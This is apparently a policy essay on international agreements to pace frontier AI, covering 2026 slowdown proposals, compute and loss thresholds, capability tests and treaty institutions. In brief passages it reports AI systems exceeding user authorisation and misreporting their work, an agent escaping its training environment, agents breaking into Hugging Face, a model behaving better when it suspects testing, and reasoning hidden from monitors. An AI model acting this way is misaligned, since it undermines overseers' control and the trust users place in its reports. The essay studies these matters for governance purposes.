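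The accident at Sverdlovsk strongly suggested a breach ten years before Pasechnik defected. When a party explains an accident badly and will not open the site, that is evidence of a breach, though not proof. The convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site. A fourteen-year delay in detection would be too long for AI, since even a tenth of that would exceed most laboratories' lead over their closest rivals.

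### Leaving

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. Within months, the International Atomic Energy Agency found that the samples it had taken did not match the plutonium the country had declared. The agency asked for a special inspection in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it gave the three months' notice that the treaty requires for withdrawal. It suspended its withdrawal a day before the notice ran out.

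A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years. When the deal broke down in late 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would be out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It cited American threats to justify both the 1993 notice and the 2003 announcement. It carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006.

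This failure was the slowest and had the clearest warnings. An unresolved discrepancy, a refused inspection and a withdrawal notice all came ten years before the exit. Other governments also had years to negotiate between the notice and the test, though they did not succeed. An AI agreement with the same notice period would give them far less time. A party that prepared in advance and was only three months behind its rivals could catch up by the day it was legally free to leave.

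### Calls to slow down in 2026

On 29 July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies publicly called for restraint. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published with 1,386 signatures, warns that AI research may soon be automated and that progress could then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control it. It says that each company and each country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

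Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, rightly calls that request vague. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, but none committed to slowing down now. The statement is still useful evidence about the problem, because people inside competing companies agreed in writing that competition stopped them from slowing down. One signatory added that the effort "works only if it is done internationally" and that a bad version could make things worse.

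Dario Amodei's first essay on pacing followed in September. As Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, it proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with nearly the same access as an employee, joint control of the pace by democratic governments and industry, and coordination between the United States and China while American export controls stay in place. Anthropic took the first step on its own and has begun working with such evaluators. Two days before the essay appeared, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had opposed slowing down, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. On 22 September, ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) noted that Amodei and Sam Altman were calling for a slowdown while pushing their own technology forward.

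The second essay, on 30 November, announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. Amodei wrote that the company wanted to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He could extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

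Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants legislation to set a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

The delay came nine months after Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, so a company can evidently hold back without having promised to. But such restraint is less useful to rivals than a promise, because they cannot plan on it and it may end without notice.

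### What a six-week delay achieves

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But the AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

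That figure comes from the group's computer model of AI progress, introduced in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding. Its main quantity is effective compute, which combines the raw computing power behind a system with the efficiency of the methods used to train it. The forecasters must decide how much effective compute each milestone needs. They used to infer this from the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to start from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They estimate how long uplift minus one takes to double and extend the trend. For example, an uplift of 1.5 would become 2 after one doubling and 3 after the next.

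The group judges a policy by comparing the model's milestone dates with and without it. Because the assumptions are uncertain, the result is a wide range of possible delays, and the published figure is the middle of that range.

The delay is so small because Anthropic's research continues. When pretraining starts in January, it will use any better methods the researchers have found by then. They lose only six weeks of help from the new model. If that model would have made them 6% faster, to take a made-up figure, getting it 42 days late would set them back by 6% of 42 days' work, or about two and a half days.

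Other measures look more effective in the same kind of modelling. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long waiting periods would delay superintelligence. Lifland instead estimated the delay to AI that fully automates AI research and to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
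| --- | --- |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | About 2 weeks to automated AI research and 4 weeks to automated white-collar work (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to automated AI research and 3.5–5 months to automated white-collar work (Lifland) |
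| Cap of 15% on the share of compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year (Larsen and Dean) |

Even the waiting periods add fairly little time, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume, generously, that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. In his first essay, Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain a year or two, and only the cap on research compute comes close to that.

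These estimates are not independent, since they come from the same group or its model. The group's forecasts have also changed a lot. In December 2025 it expected coding to be fully automated three to five years later than its earlier model had implied. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 all the group's forecasters thought AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a deliberate slowdown. They changed their minds after METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate.

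The estimated effect of a delay is probably more reliable than the forecast dates, because the forecasts with and without the delay share the same assumptions. The estimate would still be too low if new pretrained models matter more to research than the forecasters assume, and Lifland thinks two to three days is a slight underestimate. It also leaves out the effect of the security work that Anthropic says the time is for. Six weeks of that work could stop a thief from copying the next model, which might slow a follower by much more than three days.

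If the estimate is about right, however, the delay also hurt Anthropic less than Amodei's description suggests. Anthropic loses some weeks of sales from its next model but very little ground in research. Investors did not seem alarmed. The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, though one morning's share price is weak evidence.

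Häggström (2026) thinks the 14-day wait is far too short, and wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that it left him nearly speechless. He supposed that Claude might reach the dangerous level of capability after six more generations, in which case the waits would total only 84 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind the delay. Amodei believes that Anthropic can lead other companies to better practices by example, and that this works best if it is at the front of the race. Mowshowitz replies that a company at the front also pulls the others towards superintelligence.

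Amodei thinks a full pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland, by contrast, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably need an international agreement. Parrack (2026) is more hopeful. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, he estimates that the United States has about nine times China's computing power for AI and argues that it has room to slow down. If he is right, American laboratories have more room for restraint than they have used, provided they slow down together.

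### The model OpenAI did not release

The best evidence that a company will hold back a finished product comes from OpenAI. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen just short on safety. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within what users had authorised, and the other tested whether it truthfully reported what it had done.

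OpenAI's decision to give up a planned launch within weeks of its date is evidence that competition does not always win. The company said publicly that its newest model was in some respects worse than the old one. It had also paused development of other models over similar concerns, as Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*.

This was a fairly easy case, though, because OpenAI could still sell the predecessor, and a model that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. Cancelling the release also left OpenAI with the model and what it had learned by training it. A harder test would be a model that is safe enough for customers but too useful for building its successor, when a rival is about to overtake the company.

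Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that the company should not have been the one to make it. OpenAI chose the tests, set the passing standard and judged the result, and another company with the same scores could have decided differently. Governments can intervene, at least within their own borders. In June, according to Parekh, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's.

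## Choosing what the agreement limits

OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra by tests it had chosen itself. An agreement between states needs a limit that outsiders can also check. Its drafters have six main options, each with at least one serious weakness. They could limit chips and data centres, the compute used in a single training run, the capabilities a model shows in tests, the use of AI to do AI research, deployment, or superintelligence itself (AI far more capable than people at almost everything).

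| Object of the limit | Can outsiders measure it? | How closely does it follow the danger? | How could a laboratory game it? | What useful work does it stop? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and data centres | Yes, if they are large | Loosely, through total research capacity | Smuggle chips or spread them over small sites | A lot, since the same chips serve customers and other science |
| Training compute | Partly, from chip records | Less closely every year | Find methods that need less compute | Little at first, more as the limit falls |
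| Tested capabilities | Only with access to the model | Closely, where a good test exists | Make the model do badly in the test | Safe uses of any model over the limit |
| Automated AI research | Only from inside the company | Closely, for runaway acceleration | Book research as product work | Some safety research |
| Deployment | Yes | Poorly, since it misses internal use | Keep the best model in-house | Customers' use of the model |
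| Superintelligence as such | Not before it exists | Closely, by definition | Dispute the definition | Whatever good superintelligence could do |

### How a compute limit ages

The case for limiting compute is mostly practical. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) prefer compute limits to capability tests because no test can find a danger that nobody has thought of. Compute can also be measured objectively, some laws already use it, and regulators can act on it before a dangerous model exists. The researchers also want controls on chips, such as hardware that stops after a set number of operations, licences that expire and a global register of who owns which chips.

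Some proposals limit the speed of a whole cluster, often to 10^20 operations a second. A cluster that fast could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under 12 days if it ran at full speed throughout. Unlike a limit on single training runs, a limit on cluster speed also slows a laboratory's experiments.

A fixed compute limit becomes less restrictive over time because algorithmic efficiency keeps improving. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a training run at the limit t years after signing achieves what would have taken g^t times the limit at signing. With g = 3, that is 1.7 times the limit after six months and 9 times after two years.

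The value of g is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That puts g at about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

| | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| g = 1.8 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
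| g = 3 | 1.7 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| g = 5.3 | 2.3 times | 5.3 times | 28 times |

That estimate covers pretraining up to 2023. Epoch AI, a research group, has since used an index of finished models' capabilities to separate the gains from more compute from the gains from better software. The most recent figure, from Vladimir Nesov's comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), is only an informed guess that new pretraining methods that arrived in 2026 brought about a threefold gain.

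Existing laws have already aged in this way. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and at g = 3 a run of that size now achieves what would then have taken about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same threshold. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, often far less. Anthropic has been asking since June for the legal threshold to be lowered to 10^25 FLOP. At g = 3, that tenfold cut would offset about 25 months of progress.

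backslashN called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would publish advances in algorithms on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster big enough to use them. If a frontier model needs less compute than the planners thought, a small unwatched cluster becomes dangerous sooner. Nesov is less alarmed, because Anthropic said "most" models and its largest may have used more. He guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that the new methods would bring an equally capable model down to about 10^26. Even so, another year of the same progress would put it well below.

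An agreement can lower its limit as efficiency improves. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using a broad set of capability tests to decide when. If a score that once took 10^26 FLOP now takes 4 × 10^25, the parties would have a reason to lower the limit to that level through their agreed procedure. But a lower limit affects more people. At g = 3, a limit that starts at 10^26 has to drop 81-fold in four years to stay equally strict. A modern chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, so about 140 of them running for 100 days would then reach the limit. Many universities could own such a cluster, and inspectors would struggle to find them all. Compute is therefore a good basis for an agreement that has to start soon, but a poor one for an agreement meant to last a decade.

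### Perplexity, OpenAI's proposed yardstick

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring the model itself by its perplexity, a score of how well it predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued for using this score as a common measure to compare developers and set safety standards.

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Suppose it gave the four tokens that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. This means its uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each of the four tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which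 is 1.39 for the weaker model and 0.69 for the better one.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. If these losses are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity has fallen from 2.7 to 2.1, and OpenAI expects the further abilities at a perplexity of around 2.

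Under Pachocki's plan, each laboratory would adopt common limits based on loss and other measures. It would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour to an agreed standard. Loss is useful because it sums up a broad range of abilities in one number and can still show improvement after models reach the maximum score on ordinary tests. A laboratory can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

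On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that laboratories should agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They did not say where that limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that crossed it. In September, after an agent escaped the closed environment it was training in, OpenAI acted alone in suspending the training and testing of its strongest models, which it says it did "at a real competitive cost".

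### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the losses of Anthropic's models and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning, which is its most damaging flaw as a measure. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

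| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually sets "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

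Loss is also easy to game. A laboratory under a limit wants its loss to look worse than it is, and it can do this by changing how it ends the pretraining run or by adding other training goals. Neither change has to make the finished product much worse, and customers don't pay for a low loss. Kaplan thinks it is harder to make a model look weak on a capability index, because the company must either sell a worse product or lie.

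Finally, Kaplan fears that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic put four recent models through the same audit for misaligned behaviour, in which a lower score is better. From smallest to largest, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. This evidence is preliminary, as Kaplan admits, because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it might be in a test, and it may have behaved better for the auditors. More pretraining also carries a danger, because OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning see less of what the model does.

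Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, but each company uses its own texts and units, so these figures don't show which model predicts better. Mowshowitz, who welcomed OpenAI's figures in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), thinks this makes loss hard to regulate, though still useful for tracking one company's models over time. An international body could remove some of the differences by running every model on the same texts and measuring the loss per character. It would still have to stop laboratories from leaving that kind of text out of their training data.

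Kaplan's main point is convincing, since OpenAI's own models show that a limit on loss alone would stop the wrong model. But because a very low loss reliably indicates a capable model, an agreement could still make testing compulsory below a certain loss, as long as a higher loss never exempts a model from tests.

Writing the rules around reinforcement learning alone would be just as risky. In January 2025, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned that most AI laws assumed progress would come from ever larger pretraining, just as companies were turning to other methods. This described OpenAI well at the time, since its pretraining loss barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But in 2026 pretraining improved steeply again.

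### Tests, automated research and deployment

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators working inside the laboratories would check the numbers.

A capability index tracks general ability much better than compute or loss does. Kaplan argues that nobody would want to understate a model's score, but that argument is weaker for models that are not for sale, which matter most for a race. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. The company would lose no customers if that internal model did badly in an inspector's test, so inspectors would have to run the tests themselves and work hard to get the model to perform. Two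 models with the same score could also differ greatly in how much they would help someone make a virus, so an agreement needs separate tests for dangerous abilities.

The gap between internal and released models is also the main weakness of a limit on deployment. Such a limit is easy to observe and matters a great deal for open-weight models, which developers can't recall after release. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were still in testing, so a rule about releases would not have applied to them. It would also let a laboratory use its best model to build the next one.

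A limit on automated research would directly address that last problem, and OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want to avoid self-improvement without human oversight. Larsen and Dean propose a numerical version, a cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research. The cap would not affect customers, but an inspector would have to decide what counts as research. If engineers run an experiment to make a coding assistant faster, and the result later speeds up training, a laboratory could honestly classify the experiment as either research or product work. The cap would also slow some safety research unless the agreement exempted it, and an exemption would give laboratories another category in which to report their work.

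### Red lines and bans

Some campaigners want governments to decide first what AI must never do and leave measurement for later. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, published in September 2025 at the start of the UN General Assembly, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear and verifiable prohibitions with robust enforcement. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety organised it. More than 300 prominent people signed, including Pachocki and 15 winners of Nobel Prizes or the Turing Award.

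With less than four weeks left, governments have not reached such an agreement. The closest they have come is the 22-country declaration on human control in September. The United States and China accept one of the campaign's examples, that AI should not decide to launch nuclear weapons, but they accepted it before the campaign began.

The campaign presents red lines as the minimum that even rival states can agree on. Rivals may be able to agree on some of them, but those would do little to restrain a race. The campaign's examples of red lines on the use of AI cover nuclear command, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, impersonation of humans, children's safety and mass persuasion, and a laboratory could respect all six while developing its next model as fast as it can.

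The example limits on what AI systems themselves can do address the problem more directly but are harder to apply. One would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. It is unclear whether the July incident would count, since OpenAI had not released the agents and lawyers could argue for months about whether Hugging Face is critical infrastructure. Leaving such definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats helped the campaign collect signatures, but most of the work remains to be done.

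Other campaigners want to prohibit superintelligence altogether. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, argues that governments should do so now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Timing is a strong argument for a ban, because a limit that depends on tests takes effect only after someone has built a model with the dangerous ability, and with superintelligence that may be too late. A ban also doesn't become outdated as algorithms improve, because it is defined by the outcome rather than the amount of compute. And no country would have to give up a system it already has.

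Critics of a ban on superintelligence object that nobody can say where superintelligence begins. A system that outperforms every mathematician but cannot run a small shop might or might not qualify. Inspectors have to look for large training runs or high test scores because they cannot look for superintelligence itself. A ban therefore needs the same thresholds as any other limit, and they become outdated in the same way.

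The other objection is that a ban would give up the benefits of smarter AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) gives new treatments for disease, faster science and defence against cyberattacks as reasons to keep building it, though it also says that never building superintelligence would be better than losing control of it. Supporters of a ban can answer that it need not be permanent. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 asked for a prohibition that would last until there is broad scientific consensus that development can be safe, and strong public support. The main difference between such a ban and OpenAI's proposal is that the ban would stop development until those conditions were met, whereas OpenAI would continue up to a limit it has not yet specified.

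### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Every threshold in these proposals is partly a guess, because no one knows at what capability people would lose control of AI. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment on how this kind of uncertainty affects cooperation. Groups of ten students in Germany played a game for real money. Each player had ten chips that cost €0.10 each to contribute and ten that cost €1 each, and every chip contributed paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, a disaster cost every player €15. Players could announce targets and make pledges beforehand, but neither was binding.

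When players knew that their group needed 150 chips to avoid a loss, most groups contributed enough. Making the size of the loss uncertain, anywhere between €10 and €20, did little harm to cooperation. But when the number of chips needed could be anywhere between 100 and 200, cooperation collapsed.

The payoffs explain why. Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150 and each player is about to contribute 15 chips. A player who holds back one €1 chip saves €0.95, since the chip would have returned €0.05, but loses €15 because the group misses the threshold. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one chip changes the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to that player. The player now gains by holding back, even though the chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole. With these payoffs, that incentive disappears only if the range of possible thresholds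 is narrower than about 16 chips. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range and found that behaviour did differ markedly between the two sides of a dividing line.

A game played by students for small sums can't predict what governments will do. Cooperation was easier in the game than it would be between laboratories, because no player could win anything by crossing the threshold first. But each player controlled only a tenth of the chips, which made cooperation harder than in an AI race, where one leading laboratory's restraint could change the risk a great deal.

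Still, the experiments suggest that governments can cooperate even if they disagree about how bad a disaster would be, as long as they roughly agree on where it begins. Research to find that point may therefore help an agreement more than another estimate of the damage. Such research could, for example, identify the capability level at which monitors stop catching a model that tries to evade them. For this reason, OpenAI's suggestion that the first limit should depend on monitoring is sensible.

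Scientists may not narrow the range in time, but the parties can set a precise limit themselves and agree on a definite consequence for crossing it. For instance, they could agree that no laboratory may use a model above a stated capability score, even internally, until inspectors have confirmed that monitors catch 99% of the model's attempts to evade them. The exact score would be somewhat arbitrary, but a laboratory just below it and its rivals would know what would happen if the laboratory crossed it.

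## Choosing the kind of body

A rule like that needs someone to set the score, enter the laboratory and certify the monitors. Most designers have looked to existing organisations for a model. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* reviews 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorts them into seven models by what each would do. The table compares six kinds of body that could carry out these tasks.

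| Kind of body | What it does | Its powers | What it changes in a race | Where the likeness to AI ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific panel (IPCC, climate) | Assesses evidence for governments | None over states or companies | How dangerous each party thinks racing is | Companies hold much of the evidence about AI |
| Standards body (ICAO, aviation) | Writes common technical rules | Audits of governments | Whether foreign rivals can undercut a careful laboratory | An airliner has to land abroad, but a laboratory can use its model at home |
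| Inspectorate (IAEA, nuclear; OPCW, chemical weapons) | Checks sites and materials | Entry to sites, reports of breaches | Detection time | Nobody can copy uranium |
| Joint laboratory (CERN, physics; Intelsat, satellites) | Builds costly technology for its members | Control of what it builds | The number of rivals, if members close their own projects | Neither technology could make its owner dominant |
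| Light treaty secretariat (Biological Weapons Convention) | Organises meetings, collects reports | Almost none | Little, unless the parties check each other | Satellites can count missile silos but can't see what a chip computes |
| Regime complex (climate) | Divides the work among separate bodies | Different for each body | Depends on which bodies exist | AI can change faster than several bodies can coordinate |

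The UN already has a scientific panel for AI, which could aid restraint mainly by changing what governments believe. But the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had an easier start. Nearly two decades of international assessments preceded it, according to a critic cited by the Institute for Law & AI. Climate scientists can also measure the temperature without relying on oil companies, whereas an AI panel would need some of its data from AI companies.

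A standards body and an inspectorate differ mainly in whom they check. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that a body on the aviation model would certify countries, while one on the nuclear model would monitor individual firms and facilities. For example, the aviation model would check whether American law makes OpenAI report its training runs, while the nuclear model could send an inspector to the data centre. Governments give up less under the aviation model, but it works badly if a government helps its own laboratory cheat, as the Soviet government did with Biopreparat.

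A small secretariat leaves all the checking to the parties. This arrangement failed under the Biological Weapons Convention, which gave the parties no right to inspect. The START treaties on nuclear missiles also left verification to Washington and Moscow, but they let each side inspect the other. So a small secretariat can be enough when the parties have the right and the means to check each other.

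CERN exists because particle accelerators became too expensive for small European countries to build alone, and frontier AI is becoming similarly expensive. But no rule stops a CERN member from building its own accelerator. A joint AI laboratory would add another competitor to the race unless it came with a ban on frontier AI development outside it.

### Belfield's four institutions

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge would build up an international system in stages, starting from national law. It would have four parts.

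- National regulators would require companies to give notice of any training run above 10^26 FLOP, and later to get approval for it. They would audit data centres and could eventually block a release.
- An International AI Agency would write common standards, monitor compliance and share benefits. It would grow out of the safety institutes and the summits, and would begin trial inspections of data centres only in the last of five phases.
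- Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export the most advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards.
- A partnership of the United States, its allies and leading companies would gradually take over frontier training.

The chips agreement would provide a way to enforce the other parts. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a country that lost its supply would fall behind. Chips are also easier to control than nuclear goods. Each item on the international list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, but Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps of AI chip production.

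Some of this has become outdated since 2024. Belfield expected the compute threshold to rise with the size of the largest models, but the danger now seems to require lowering it. The safety institutes and summits that were supposed to grow into the agency have since moved away from safety.

Belfield also thinks China would probably stay outside the agency, and that a joint American-Chinese project is neither feasible nor desirable. He ranks an allied project ahead of a private or a purely national one on five of seven criteria, including safety and peacefulness, but last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements. Even if they are right, the four institutions would mostly ease the race among Western companies, and the race with China would continue.

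### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty that gives China a central role. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence with present methods. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, check how their owners use them and police research. The Council would appoint the technical body's Director-General for four years, renewable once, and could recall the Director-General at any time.

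The draft's limits are far stricter than any existing law.

- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the American reporting thresholds. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and either can refuse.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.
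- The parties ban research that would make general AI more capable. Monitored runs may use only methods on an approved list.
- Countries outside the treaty get no AI chips. If sanctions fail to stop a dangerous project, members may disrupt it by other means.

The limit on clusters gives inspectors a good deal of time to catch the worst breach. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But they would pass 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so small secret runs would be easy. The research ban is meant to keep such runs from becoming more dangerous every year.

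Each Council member could veto any decision of the Technical Body. This partly meets the American objection to global governance, since a majority of other countries could not bind the United States. But the same article requires the Council to approve challenge inspections by consensus. These are inspections that one party requests at another's suspicious site. As worded, the article would let either superpower block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it. The MIRI draft relies on each superpower's own intelligence agencies to make up for blocked inspections.

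The case for the treaty draws on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) objects that the book argues much less fully for two further claims a government would have to accept: that a treaty is the best remedy and that it is needed now.

Scher and colleagues argue for urgency because once someone has trained a dangerous system, inspectors have to control how people run it as well as what they train, which requires far more intrusive checks. They say the same would be true once AI can do much of the work of AI research, which the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect soon. This supports acting soon, but it also suggests a treaty focused on training may already be too narrow.

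### One laboratory instead of many

The most direct way to end the race is to let only one laboratory develop advanced AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed an international laboratory for this purpose and a worldwide ban on training runs elsewhere above a set size. They suggested a limit of 10^24 FLOP, and cloud companies would have to block larger runs. The laboratory would first try to make provably safe models at about the level of GPT-4, then expand their abilities slowly, stopping whenever it could not prove safety. Member countries would share the benefits.

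The researchers admit that safer designs may come slowly, that one laboratory may have fewer good ideas than many laboratories would, and that a wide membership makes secrets harder to keep. They leave aside whether governments would accept the plan. *Taking control* (2023) combines the same consortium with a global cap on compute, so that the consortium could do its research without racing.

MAGIC ends the race only if the ban works. In the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with no rivals has no reason to cut precautions. But if other laboratories kept training in secret, the consortium would have to keep up with them or fall behind. The ban therefore contributes most to ending the race, and the laboratory gives countries a reason to accept the ban.

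"Intelsat for AGI" is a version with fewer members and more American control. Intelsat, founded in 1964, was an international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, which could have built the network alone, chose to share it, largely for prestige in the Cold War. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5% from other members. The network covered the globe within five years. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for over a decade, and its Soviet rival remained tiny.

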